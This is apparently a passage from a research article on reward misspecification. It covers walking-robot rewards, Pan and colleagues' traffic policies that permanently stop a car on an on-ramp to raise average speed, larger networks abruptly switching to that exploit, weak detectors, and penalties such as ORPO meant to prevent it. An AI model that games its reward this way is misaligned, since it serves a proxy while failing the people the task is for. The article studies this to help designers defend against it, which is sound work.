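Here c is the commanded speed and v is the actual speed, both in metres per second. The term is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The full version combines forward and sideways speed, and a similar term covers turning. Researchers still use this form. For example, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) used it in *FT-WBC* to train four-legged robots to cope with damaged joints.

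Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s. A robot that walks at a steady 0.4 m/s has an error of 0.1 m/s and earns exp(−0.04), or about 0.96 per step, although it falls a metre behind every ten seconds. A robot that alternates between 0 and 1 m/s keeps pace on average, but its error is always 0.5 m/s, so it earns exp(−1), or about 0.37 per step, the same as a robot that stands still.

The first robot loses so little reward by falling behind that doing so can be the best policy. The full reward also penalizes motor torque and jerky movement, so if walking at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s reduces those penalties by more than 0.04 per step, the slower walk earns more reward.

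The reward for standing still rises as the commanded speed falls, from 0.21 per step at 0.625 m/s to 0.53 at 0.4 m/s and 0.96 at 0.1 m/s. As with Hopper's upright bonus, a robot without a reliable gait may earn more by standing still than by trying to walk.

Some robots in Zhong and colleagues' tests seem to have done this. The researchers locked one leg joint, a fault that was not included in training, and commanded the robots to move at 0.4 m/s. Without the module that estimates which joint has failed, 76% of the robots stayed on their feet, averaged over six joints. Their average speed error was 0.31 m/s, which suggests that most barely moved forward. With the module, 91% stayed up and the error fell to 0.02 m/s. The module gave the policy better information about the robot's body, while the speed reward stayed the same.

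*Learning to Walk in Minutes* used the distance each robot covered to set the difficulty of its terrain, but not to calculate its reward. Each robot started in the middle of an 8 m square of terrain. If it walked off the edge, it started its next episode on harder terrain. If it covered less than half the distance its command called for, it moved to easier terrain. A robot that stood still would therefore be moved to easier terrain, but one that walked at 0.4 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s would not.

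### Paying for time in the air

A reward for steady speed also encourages tiny steps, because they keep the body from surging and slowing. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, give this as the reason why speed-tracking robots need an extra reward for longer steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, says only that longer steps look better. Its extra term is

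t_air − 0.5

where t_air is the number of seconds a foot has spent in the air. The robot receives this amount when the foot lands. A swing of 0.3 seconds costs 0.2, a swing of 0.5 seconds costs nothing, and a longer one earns a bonus.

The air-time term has twice the weight of the speed term, but the robot receives it only at landings, while it receives the speed term 50 times a second. The table gives the combined total over ten seconds for a four-legged robot, in units where one step at exactly the right speed earns 1. The total assumes that each foot spends as long on the ground as in the air, and it excludes the other reward terms.

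| Behaviour | Command of 0.1 m/s | Command of 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at the right speed, 0.1 s swings | 340 | 340 |
| Walk at the right speed, 0.3 s swings | 473 | 473 |
| Walk at the right speed, 0.5 s swings | 500 | 500 |
| Stand on all four feet | 480 | 184 |
| Stand with one foot raised, then lower it | 499 | 203 |

The term strongly discourages very short steps. At 0.5 m/s, walking with any of these swing durations earns much more than standing. But at 0.1 m/s, a robot with 0.3-second swings would earn more by stopping. A robot that held a foot up for ten seconds at that speed would earn almost as much as the best walker in the table.

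A competitor in a simulated-walking contest, posting as luckeciano, found a reward where this balance was much worse. The positive part of the score came from a bonus for staying alive and from the duration of footsteps. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, luckeciano reported that an agent had earned 47 points with a single long footstep and lost only about 10 for effort and for not moving at the target speed. The agent could therefore collect most of the available reward without leaving its starting position.

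A reward proportional to footstep duration measures sustained behaviour, but it doesn't ensure walking, because one ten-second footstep earns as much as twenty half-second ones. The competitor warned that top entries might not walk at all and suggested changing the weights or adding a reward for movement. An organiser thanked them, but the discussion doesn't record a change to the reward.

Newer air-time rewards limit how much reward a robot can get from one long stride. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a humanoid at each time step while a foot's time in the air is within a set range. Once the foot has been up for too long, the robot gets no more reward for it until it lands and lifts again.

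*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang et al., 2026) caps the reward instead. When the humanoid is commanded to move and has one foot down, its reward at each time step is how long that foot has been down or how long the other has been up, whichever is shorter, up to a maximum of 0.4. This still favours standing on one leg, because a robot that switches feet every 0.4 seconds averages 0.2 per time step, while one that stays on one leg gets 0.4 at every time step after the first 0.4 seconds.

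The weights make this harmless in most cases. The air-time term has a weight of 0.15, so balancing on one leg gains an extra 0.03 per step. The speed term has a weight of 1, so a robot balancing in place when commanded to move at 0.5 m/s would lose about 0.63 per step, assuming the usual tolerance of 0.25. Niu and colleagues turn off the air-time term when the command is close to zero and instead reward the robot for keeping both feet down.

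### Stepping in time with a clock

A designer can also specify when each foot should be on the ground. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot. A clock runs repeatedly from 0 to 1, and the reward depends on its reading φ:

R = β + Σ cᵢ · Iᵢ(φ) · qᵢ

Each q is a measurement, such as the force on a foot. I is 1 during the part of the cycle when that measurement matters and 0 otherwise, changing smoothly between the two. The coefficient c sets the size and sign of each term, and β is a constant. During a foot's swing phase, the robot loses reward for any force on the foot, so it learns to lift the foot. During the stance phase, it loses reward if the foot moves, so it learns to plant the foot.

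The timing offset between the feet determines the gait. With the feet half a cycle apart, the robot walks or runs, and with no offset it hops. Siekmann and colleagues trained policies to walk, run, hop, gallop and skip without recorded movements to copy, and showed these gaits on the real robot.

Each measurement here is taken at a single moment, but the reward covers a whole stride because the required measurements change with the clock. The policy needs the clock reading as an input because the same posture can be right at one point in the cycle and wrong at another.

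Later versions are simpler. *Architecture Is All You Need* (Werner, Yang and Ames, 2025) gives a humanoid one point for each foot whose contact with the ground matches the clock. Each foot should be down for the first 55% of its cycle. When the command is zero, both feet should stay down, so the same term also rewards standing.

*A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term that gives about 1 for a match and −0.3 for a mismatch, alongside penalties like Siekmann and colleagues'. The table shows the per-step value of each clock term for two-legged robots, before weighting, when the clock calls for walking.

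| Clock term | Standing still | Marching on the spot | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siekmann and colleagues: force and foot-speed penalties | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues: contact match | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Werner and colleagues: contact match | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |

The figures assume perfect timing and ignore the smoothing. All three terms reward stepping more than standing, but they reward marching on the spot as much as walking, so the robot still needs a reward for speed. In the reward that Siekmann and colleagues used for several gaits at once, the clock penalties had a weight of 0.4 and the speed penalty had a weight of 0.3. If commanded to move at 0.5 m/s, a standing robot would lose about 0.59 per step and a marching one about 0.19.

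Li and colleagues trained humanoids with the example reward from Isaac Lab, a robot-training toolkit, and commanded them to walk at 0.625 m/s. After 200,000 training steps, the robots kept their balance but stayed where they were. Li and colleagues then added their two clock terms and a reward for following a planned sequence of joint angles, and the robots walked at the commanded speed.

The clock terms may not be the main reason the robots walked. The planned movement took a 0.25 m step every 0.4 seconds, or 0.625 m/s, so a robot that copied it would walk at the right speed. Li and colleagues also trained robots with only the clock terms, but compared them on how long they stayed upright, not on whether they walked.

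Robots can also follow a clock in ways the designer didn't intend. When Siekmann and colleagues trained one policy on a range of gaits, it often stuttered instead of hopping with its feet together. Policies trained only to hop did not have this problem. The team penalized the distance between the feet, but only when both feet had the same timing.

The main drawback of a clock is that the designer has to choose the rhythm. Werner and colleagues' robot takes a step every 0.4 seconds, so it can go faster only by taking longer steps. A leap over a wide gap would keep both feet in the air when at least one is scheduled to be on the ground. The set rhythm matters less for ordinary obstacles. Werner and colleagues' humanoid crossed stairs and ledges, and Cassie ran down five steps and hopped on and off a pavement.

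### Adding up the error

None of these terms makes a robot recover ground it has lost. Control engineers have a standard remedy for a similar problem, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains with a robot climbing a slope. If the controller sets the driving force in proportion to the current speed error, the robot settles at a speed below the command, because it needs a constant force to counter gravity and gets one only while there is an error. If the controller also adds up past errors, the accumulated total can supply that force after the current error has gone.

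*Feelbert* (2025), a controller for four-legged robots, similarly adds up speed commands to calculate where the body should be. The body sways as the robot walks, and following this target position brings it back if the swaying has pushed it off course.

Xia and colleagues put the same idea into a reward. Alongside the usual speed term, their humanoid receives

exp(−‖I‖²/ℓ²), where I = ∫(c − v) dt

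I is the accumulated difference between the commanded and actual motion, and ℓ sets how large a difference the reward tolerates. The speed term has a weight of 2 and this "command-integral" term has a weight of 1. The paper lists the term in an appendix without explaining it and doesn't report training without it, so its effect is unknown. It was presumably included to stop the robot from steadily falling behind the commanded motion.

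The next table shows how it could do so when the command is 0.5 m/s for ten seconds, with ℓ set to 0.5 m for the example. The first two scores are averages per step, and the last column combines them using Xia and colleagues' weights.

| Behaviour | Distance | Speed term | Accumulated-error term | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.5 m/s | 5 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Steady 0.4 m/s | 4 m | 0.96 | 0.44 | 2.36 |
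| Alternate between 0 and 1 m/s every 0.2 s | 5 m | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.72 |
| Stand for 5 s, then move at 1 m/s | 5 m | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Stand still | 0 m | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

With the speed term alone, the last three behaviours earn the same reward. The accumulated-error term separates them. It heavily penalises a steady shortfall of 0.1 m/s but barely penalises surges within a stride, because they cancel out before much error builds up. This suits legged robots, which, as *Physical AI* notes, tolerate a limited, repeating error in exchange for softer impacts and lower energy use.

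The term is less useful once a robot is far behind. At half a metre behind, catching up by 10 cm raises the term from 0.37 to 0.53. At two metres behind, the same gain raises it by less than 0.000001. A robot that has been stuck for a few seconds would therefore have almost no incentive to make up the lost distance. Catching up also lowers the speed term, since the robot has to move faster than commanded.

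Small heading errors add up too. A robot that faces 5 degrees off course can match its commanded speed and still end up 44 cm to one side after 5 m. *TAPNAV* (2026) compared two humanoid controllers in 30 simulated trials each, with a sequence of targets and no correction along the way. The controller that followed speed commands drifted off the route as its heading errors accumulated, and it drifted further than the one that followed target positions for each footstep.

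A designer who only wants to detect drift can measure it in testing without changing the reward. *ADAPT* (2026), another humanoid study, reports both the speed error at each step and how far the robot has moved sideways and turned by the end of the test.

### Rewarding only arrival

Rudin and colleagues dropped the speed command altogether. They gave a four-legged robot a target between 1 and 5 m away and six seconds to get there. During the last second only, the robot earned

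1/(1 + d²)

at each step, where d is its distance from the target in metres. The robot could choose its own route, speed and gait, and the task reward did not depend on how it got there. Penalties for effort, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout.

They compared this with speed tracking and with a version that gave the same position reward at every step. The table shows the hardest terrain that each type of policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated trials.

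| Terrain | Speed tracking | Position reward throughout | Position reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Tall obstacles (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The gap shows why speed tracking did badly. The robot has to speed up, leap, and slow down after it lands, and each of these lowers its reward if the commanded speed is constant. To get out of the deep pit, the robot put its front feet on the edge and pushed up with its back knees.

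On gaps and pits, a position reward given throughout achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the end-only reward's improvement over speed tracking, so much of the benefit there came from removing the speed command. On stairs and slopes, it did worse than speed tracking, and only the end-only reward did better. A robot rewarded at every step for being close to the target does best by rushing there, which is a poor way to climb a steep slope.

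Rudin and colleagues made the test easier in one respect for the speed-tracking robots, which passed if they covered 4 m, even if they then crashed. But the speed command was always 1 m/s, and a planner that varied it might have got a speed-tracking robot over a wider gap. Rudin and colleagues also didn't tune the version that gave the position reward throughout, so tuning might have raised its scores.

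The real robot jumped a 0.6 m gap and climbed a 0.55 m box, although the climb needed an external motion-capture system to track the robot's position. In simulation, the policies used less motor effort per metre than speed-tracking policies at low speeds, with little difference at high speeds.

### Leaping late and waiting to sprint

The robot could also exploit the arrival reward. If the rewarded period was too short, the robot jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment, much as Pardo and colleagues' Hopper leapt just before its time limit. A real robot that did this would have crashed. Rudin and colleagues made the period long enough that the robot had to stop at the target in a stable position.

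Robots also learned to wait and then sprint, because discounting shrinks late penalties more than early ones. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot has 250 time steps to arrive. If it walks steadily, it loses 1 point for effort at each time step. If it waits for 200 time steps and then sprints, it loses 10 points at each of the last 50. Sprinting doubles the total penalty from 250 points to 500, but after discounting, the penalty is about 53 points for sprinting and 92 for walking steadily.

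| Choice | Total effort | Discounted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Walk steadily | 250 | 92 |
| Wait, then sprint | 500 | 53 |

The sprint takes twice the effort, but 42% less after discounting. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each step that the robot spent moving at less than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. This is a momentary term added to repair a sustained one. A robot could still avoid the penalty by shuffling about at 0.11 m/s before sprinting, although they don't report seeing this.

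Delaying the reward also made learning harder, so Rudin and colleagues rewarded the robot for moving in the right direction early in training. They removed this extra reward once the robot received half the maximum task reward. They could instead have used potential-based shaping, which would not have needed to be removed.

Even with this help, the learner struggled to predict how much reward a state would lead to, because the reward came late and only if the robot had not crashed. Changing the random seed could make a training run fail. Rudin and colleagues collected twice as many steps from each robot before each update and cut episodes from 20 seconds to six. They also treated the time limit as a true ending, because the policy could see how much time was left. Training became more stable, but they then had to rely on the long reward period to prevent the final leap.

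Letting the robot choose its gait also had a drawback, because each training run produced a robot that walked in only one direction, often diagonally, and turned round instead of stepping sideways or backwards.

### Keeping track of time and distance

All these rewards need a record of past behaviour, such as how long a foot has been off the ground or how far the robot has fallen behind. Keeping that record is easy in simulation but can be harder on a real robot.

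The robot's computer can generate a gait clock or a countdown, but distance is harder to provide because the robot has to estimate its own speed, and small errors in that estimate accumulate. Xia and colleagues give the accumulated error only to the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward and is needed only in training. The policy gets the last 20 readings from the robot's joints and balance sensors, which cover 0.4 seconds, but not the robot's current speed.

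The critic can therefore predict the reward correctly, and the policy can learn to avoid behaviour that usually makes the robot fall behind. But a policy with 0.4 seconds of history has no information about a push five seconds ago that set the robot back half a metre, so it can't respond by making up the distance.

Rudin and colleagues also made the robot walk continuously by keeping the target 3 m ahead of it and fixing the time remaining in the countdown. In simulation, it walked 100 m this way, although it had trained only on six-second episodes. The robot walked faster when the fixed time was shorter, so an operator could control its speed with a joystick.

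## Traffic control that raised average speed by blocking cars

Stopping one car can raise the average speed of the traffic around it, whereas a robot rewarded for its own speed loses reward by standing still. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to help cars merge onto a simulated highway and rewarded the policies for the average speed of all the cars. Some policies permanently stopped a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic went faster because it no longer had to make room for merging cars, but the cars on the ramp never reached the highway.

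### A policy that drives some of the cars

The simulation has a straight stretch of highway and an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The policy drives the others. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind, and it sets that car's acceleration.

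The true objective is a short average commute with gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the full rewards for a later version of the task. Both rewards include the same terms for acceleration and for the gap between cars, so they differ only in whether they measure speed or commute time.

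For a single car that keeps moving, a higher average speed means a shorter trip. A 1 km trip takes 50 seconds at 20 m/s and 40 seconds at 25 m/s. Once there are several cars and one of them stops, a higher average speed may not mean shorter trips.

### Nine fast cars and one stuck car

Suppose ten cars each have 1 km to travel, and one of them is on a ramp. If it merges, all ten slow to 20 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25 m/s.

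| Score | Car merges | Car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Average trip, finished trips only | 50 s | 40 s |
| Average trip, counting time so far, after 60 s | 50 s | 42 s |
| Average trip, counting time so far, after 300 s | 50 s | 66 s |

At these speeds, blocking raises the average as long as fewer than a fifth of the cars are stuck. A queue behind the stopped car would eventually exceed a fifth of the cars, but the ramp holds a limited number, and if the simulator averages only over cars on the road it models, those waiting to enter don't count.

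Averaging speed over a longer window doesn't help in steady traffic. If a new car replaces each one that leaves, some car always needs to merge. The average speed is then 22.5 m/s at every moment with the ramp blocked and 20 m/s with it open, so averaging over a minute or a day gives the same two figures. Changing the discount factor makes no difference either, because blocking earns more reward at every step.

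A longer window would help if only one car had to merge. If the merge slowed everyone for 20 seconds and all ten cars then drove at 25 m/s, merging would give the higher average speed in any window longer than 40 seconds. But on a busy ramp, the next car arrives before the traffic has recovered.

A car that has been stuck for an hour and one that stopped a second ago each contribute zero to the average speed. Commute time keeps growing while a car is stuck, so a designer who wants to penalise long waits has to follow each car through its trip instead of averaging over the cars on the road at each moment.

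### Scoring a trip that has not ended

Averaging over trips requires deciding how to count cars that haven't arrived when the run ends. Leaving them out makes the measure more misleading than average speed. In the example, the average finished trip takes 40 seconds with the ramp blocked, so blocking appears to improve commute time by 20%, compared with 12.5% for speed.

The designer could instead count the time the stuck car has spent so far. This understates its commute, and blocking still scores better until the run has lasted 140 seconds. A fixed penalty for each unfinished trip would correct this in a shorter run, though in a 60-second run the penalty would have to exceed 80 seconds. The designer could also estimate the time remaining by dividing the distance left by the car's current speed, but that estimate is infinite for any stopped car, including one waiting briefly for a gap.

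A simpler method is to subtract 1 point for every second that each car is still travelling. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the total travel time so far. The reward program only has to count the cars that haven't arrived, including those waiting to get onto the ramp. Although each count covers a single moment, a car that waits longer adds more to the total penalty.

Discounting can undo this. With one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that never arrives adds a total penalty of at most 100 points, however long the run.

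| Discount factor | Cost if the car merges | Cost if the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 318 | 299 |
| 0.99 | 395 | 398 |
| 1, over a 300 s run | 500 | 660 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, merging is only just better than blocking, and at 0.98 blocking is once again better. A designer who rewards travel time instead of speed therefore still needs a horizon much longer than a trip.

### A sudden change as the networks grew

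Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They trained policies with neural networks of different widths and depths, whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the on-ramp task, the smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while the larger ones stopped the cars they controlled. This raised the proxy reward but sharply lowered the true reward, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

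They later assembled 23 policies trained on this proxy, leaving out ambiguous cases, and one author labelled seven of them problematic based on their true reward. The policy they chose as a trusted example had a single hidden layer of four units.

Braking and staying put is about as simple as a driving policy can be, so the small networks could presumably have represented it. If so, they merged because training hadn't led them to the exploit, not because merging earned more reward. A designer who tested a small network first would then learn little about how a larger one would behave.

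Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the policy could control acceleration, by rounding its commands to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. With finer control, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the decline.

The experiment on training time used a different environment, the Atari game Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane. The proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement. The true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then fell as training continued. The traffic experiments therefore tested network size and precision of control, but not longer training.

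Three of the four flawed traffic rewards produced a sudden drop, including a reward that measured speed only near the merge. Similarly, a city that monitored only its highways could improve its figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Since a sudden drop is hard to predict from smaller networks, Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each policy's actions with those of the trusted policy. For the speed proxy, the two detectors that averaged the difference over a run ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used the range of the differences did so 71% of the time, but a designer relying on it would still miss blocked ramps or raise many false alarms.

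### Judging a policy against ordinary driving

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) first explains why a designer might choose average speed as a proxy. When people drive normally, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. The proxy works within the familiar range of behaviour the designer has in mind.

Their definition represents that behaviour with a base policy. A reward is a reasonable proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can disagree about a car parked on the ramp all day, because ordinary drivers almost never do that.

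The correlation between the speed reward and the true reward depends heavily on which policy is driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation when a policy imitated human drivers, since higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same kind of on-ramp task, but they measured it over runs by the policies they were training.

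### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

If the proxy works only within ordinary driving, the policy should stay close to ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train it to maximise

proxy return − λ·√χ², where χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q

Here p is the share of time the new policy spends in each combination of state and action, and q is the base policy's share. Later time steps count for less in both shares, as in the discounted return. The sum runs over all combinations, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by q makes the penalty larger when the new policy spends time in combinations that are rare under the base policy.

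To simplify, suppose we distinguish only whether a car is standing still on the ramp, which happens 1% of the time under the base policy. Raising that to 2% gives a √χ² of about 0.1, and raising it to 50% gives 4.9. If the base policy never stops a car on the ramp, any stop makes the penalty infinite.

Developers of chat assistants commonly use a different penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions in each state without accounting for how often the policy reaches that state. This penalty can stay small even when a policy blocks the ramp. Suppose a human-like driver waiting on the ramp has a 90% chance of staying put each second, and waits ten seconds on average. A policy with a 99% chance waits 100 seconds on average, ten times as long, although the probabilities differ by only nine percentage points. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for almost any penalty on action probabilities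 alone, there is some environment in which a policy improves its penalised score and still does worse than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own penalty comes with a guarantee. If a policy enters only situations that the base policy also enters, it improves the true reward whenever its gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). With a correlation r of 0.8, a policy that stops a car on the ramp 2% of the time needs a gain of only 0.06 standard deviations, while one that does so 50% of the time needs 2.95. There may be no policy that meets this condition, and they give examples where better policies exist but none of them does.

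A continuous simulation has too many states to count the shares directly. Their algorithm, ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish between the two policies' behaviour and uses that network's output to estimate p/q.

### How well the penalty worked

For the traffic task, the base policy learned by imitating cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on actions, on states, and on states and actions together. They measured each with χ² and with KL divergence, a more common measure that penalises rare situations less steeply. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Less negative values are better.

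| Training | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 |
| States, KL | −1.34 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did about 25 times as badly as the base policy. The best penalty closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. Penalising actions alone closed 73%, so the best penalty's advantage in traffic was fairly small. Its advantage was larger in simulations of diabetes treatment and pandemic policy, where penalising actions alone improved on the base policy barely or not at all.

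Choosing the penalty's strength is harder. The best χ² penalty on states and actions had λ = 0.00004. At half that strength, the median was still good, but the runs varied so widely that at least one must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of that strength, the median fell to −54.35. Liu and colleagues point out that picking the best strength required the true reward, which the designer is supposed not to have.

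The theory suggests setting λ to the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, multiplied by √(1 − r²). In the traffic task, this value is at most 0.0002, so a cautious designer who knew nothing about the correlation r could set λ to 0.0002. That setting scored −1.85 in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, still better than the base policy.

Liu and colleagues' retest was less reassuring. At almost the same cautious strength, ORPO scored −1.06, below the base policy's −1.00, though it beat the base policy at seven of the nine strengths they tried. (The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable.) They also found that ORPO's policies spent up to 0.8% of their time in situations the base policy had never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. They blame the second network, which gets too little training to recognise these situations reliably.

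Their alternative trains the policy against the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. They can choose the assumed correlation by its worst-case score, without the true reward. In traffic, the policy chosen this way scored −0.75, compared with −0.67 for ORPO at a strength chosen using the true reward. But only two of the nine correlations they tried improved on the base policy, so a designer who guessed the correlation would probably have done worse than by leaving the drivers alone.

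### When the base policy is good enough

The penalty is most useful when a designer has recordings of acceptable behaviour but can't write down what makes it acceptable. Ordinary driving can provide such recordings, since human drivers rarely block a ramp indefinitely. Sensors can measure average speed on a real road, but measuring commutes requires following cars from start to finish. In a simulator that already tracks every car, it makes more sense to reward short trips directly, and training on this true reward gave the best result in the table.

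A poor base policy makes the penalty less useful in two ways. If the base policy often does what the designer wants to avoid, the penalty for doing it more is small. In the simplified example, if the base policy has a car standing on the ramp 25% of the time, the penalty for reaching 50% falls from 4.9 to 0.58. If the base policy rarely does the right thing, the penalty discourages that too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that there may then be no good penalty strength, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to poor behaviour and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

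They use the base policy for comparison instead. Their method trains a policy on the proxy reward, collects preferences between its runs and the base policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. The correction is meant to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly, and otherwise to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. A blocked ramp should therefore lose its high score, and the designer doesn't have to write a formula for commute time.

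In traffic, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the base policy, which had learned from only a few demonstrations. The repaired reward did no better there than a reward learned from preferences alone, although it had an advantage over one in the other environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences by computer, using the true reward to compare full 300-step runs. A person making the same comparisons would have to watch long enough to notice that the cars on the ramp weren't just waiting for a gap.

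## Robot arms that must hold a goal rather than touch it

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With one of the rewards they tried, the arm flipped the brick over instead. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick, which flipping it raises. Popov and colleagues describe the mistake slightly differently, as a grasping reward calculated from the wrong point on the brick.

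### A flipped brick stays flipped

If both bricks are 4 cm tall, the red brick's bottom face is 4 cm above the table whether the brick sits upright on the blue one or upside down beside it. In both cases it stays there until something moves it. Requiring the height to last for two seconds, or for the rest of the episode, would therefore still reward the flip. The mistake is in what the reward measures, and no change to the timing would fix it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick.

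Popov and colleagues also had a problem with timing in another version, where the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. They don't give the numbers for that version, but a later one gave 0.25 for a grasped brick and 1 for a stacked one. Suppose the arm earns these amounts at every step, has 100 steps left, and needs 10 unrewarded steps to let go and let the brick settle. Holding on earns 25, while letting go earns 90 if the brick stays on the stack and nothing if it falls, so letting go is worthwhile only if the brick stays more than 28% of the time. Early in training, the arm succeeds less often than that, so it earns more by holding on.

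Their most detailed reward also rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the stack. This presumably guided the arm all or nearly all the way to the point where the bricks counted as stacked. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

### Three ways to count a success

Researchers usually report a success rate for robot arms, so they have to decide which runs count as successes. ManiSkill's documentation defines "success_once", which counts a run if the task was successful at any step, and "success_at_end", which requires success at the last step. A third option is to report the fraction of steps on which the object is at its goal.

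The first measure is common. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses it for tasks from four simulators, including Meta-World, a widely used collection of robot-arm tasks, and explicitly counts a brief lift as a success. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier work. According to ManiSkill's documentation, success at any step is generally the only measure that matters for learning from demonstrations. One reason may be that demonstrations often stop once the task is done, so a policy that imitates them has no examples of what to do next.

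An example task is to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, with 20 steps per second and the 150-step episodes that Popov and colleagues used. The arm has to keep the cube at least 3 cm above the tabletop for 40 steps in a row. The table shows scores for four invented runs.

| Behaviour | Success once | Success at end | Steps on target | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One touch, on the last step | yes | yes | 0.7% | 1 step |
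| Forty separate touches, then stop | yes | no | 27% | 1 step |
| Two 39-step holds with a slip between, then set down | yes | no | 52% | 39 steps |
| One 40-step hold, then set down | yes | no | 27% | 40 steps |

Only the last run does the task. All four runs count as successes if the arm can succeed at any step, but only the first counts if success is judged at the end. The two 39-step holds score highest on the fraction of steps on target. Scoring the last step makes more sense when the goal is a lasting arrangement, such as a stack of bricks, than when the robot is meant to finish and put the object down.

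The share of runs that end in success can't exceed the share that succeed at any step, and the gap between them is the share that reached the goal and then lost it. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) plots both measures for two reinforcement learning algorithms and two imitation learning methods. Some of the baselines occasionally reached the goal but failed to hold it, so a comparison based only on success at any step would have overstated their performance.

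The size of the gap depends on the task as well as the policy. A cube that an arm has pushed to its target usually stays there if the arm does nothing more, but a lifted cube falls. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) trained three-fingered robots on both kinds of task and observed that dropping the cube while lifting it often loses all the progress made in the episode. The gap also disappears if the simulator ends each episode at the first success, but only because the robot then has no chance to drop the cube or move it off target.

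Some tests do require the robot to maintain the goal after reaching it. *ManiSkill* (2021), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, required a robot to open a cabinet door to 90% of its limit and then keep it still for a period of time. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) tests real robots, which must keep a stable hold on a spatula after lifting it. When they drag a mug into a six-inch square, the mug must still be inside after everything stops moving.

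Success rates can be high even under a strict rule. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to catch a tumbling object and stop it spinning. To succeed, the spacecraft had to keep its grip and hold the object within tolerance for a set period, a requirement meant to reject runs that met the tolerance only briefly. The spacecraft succeeded in 995 of 1,000 trials.

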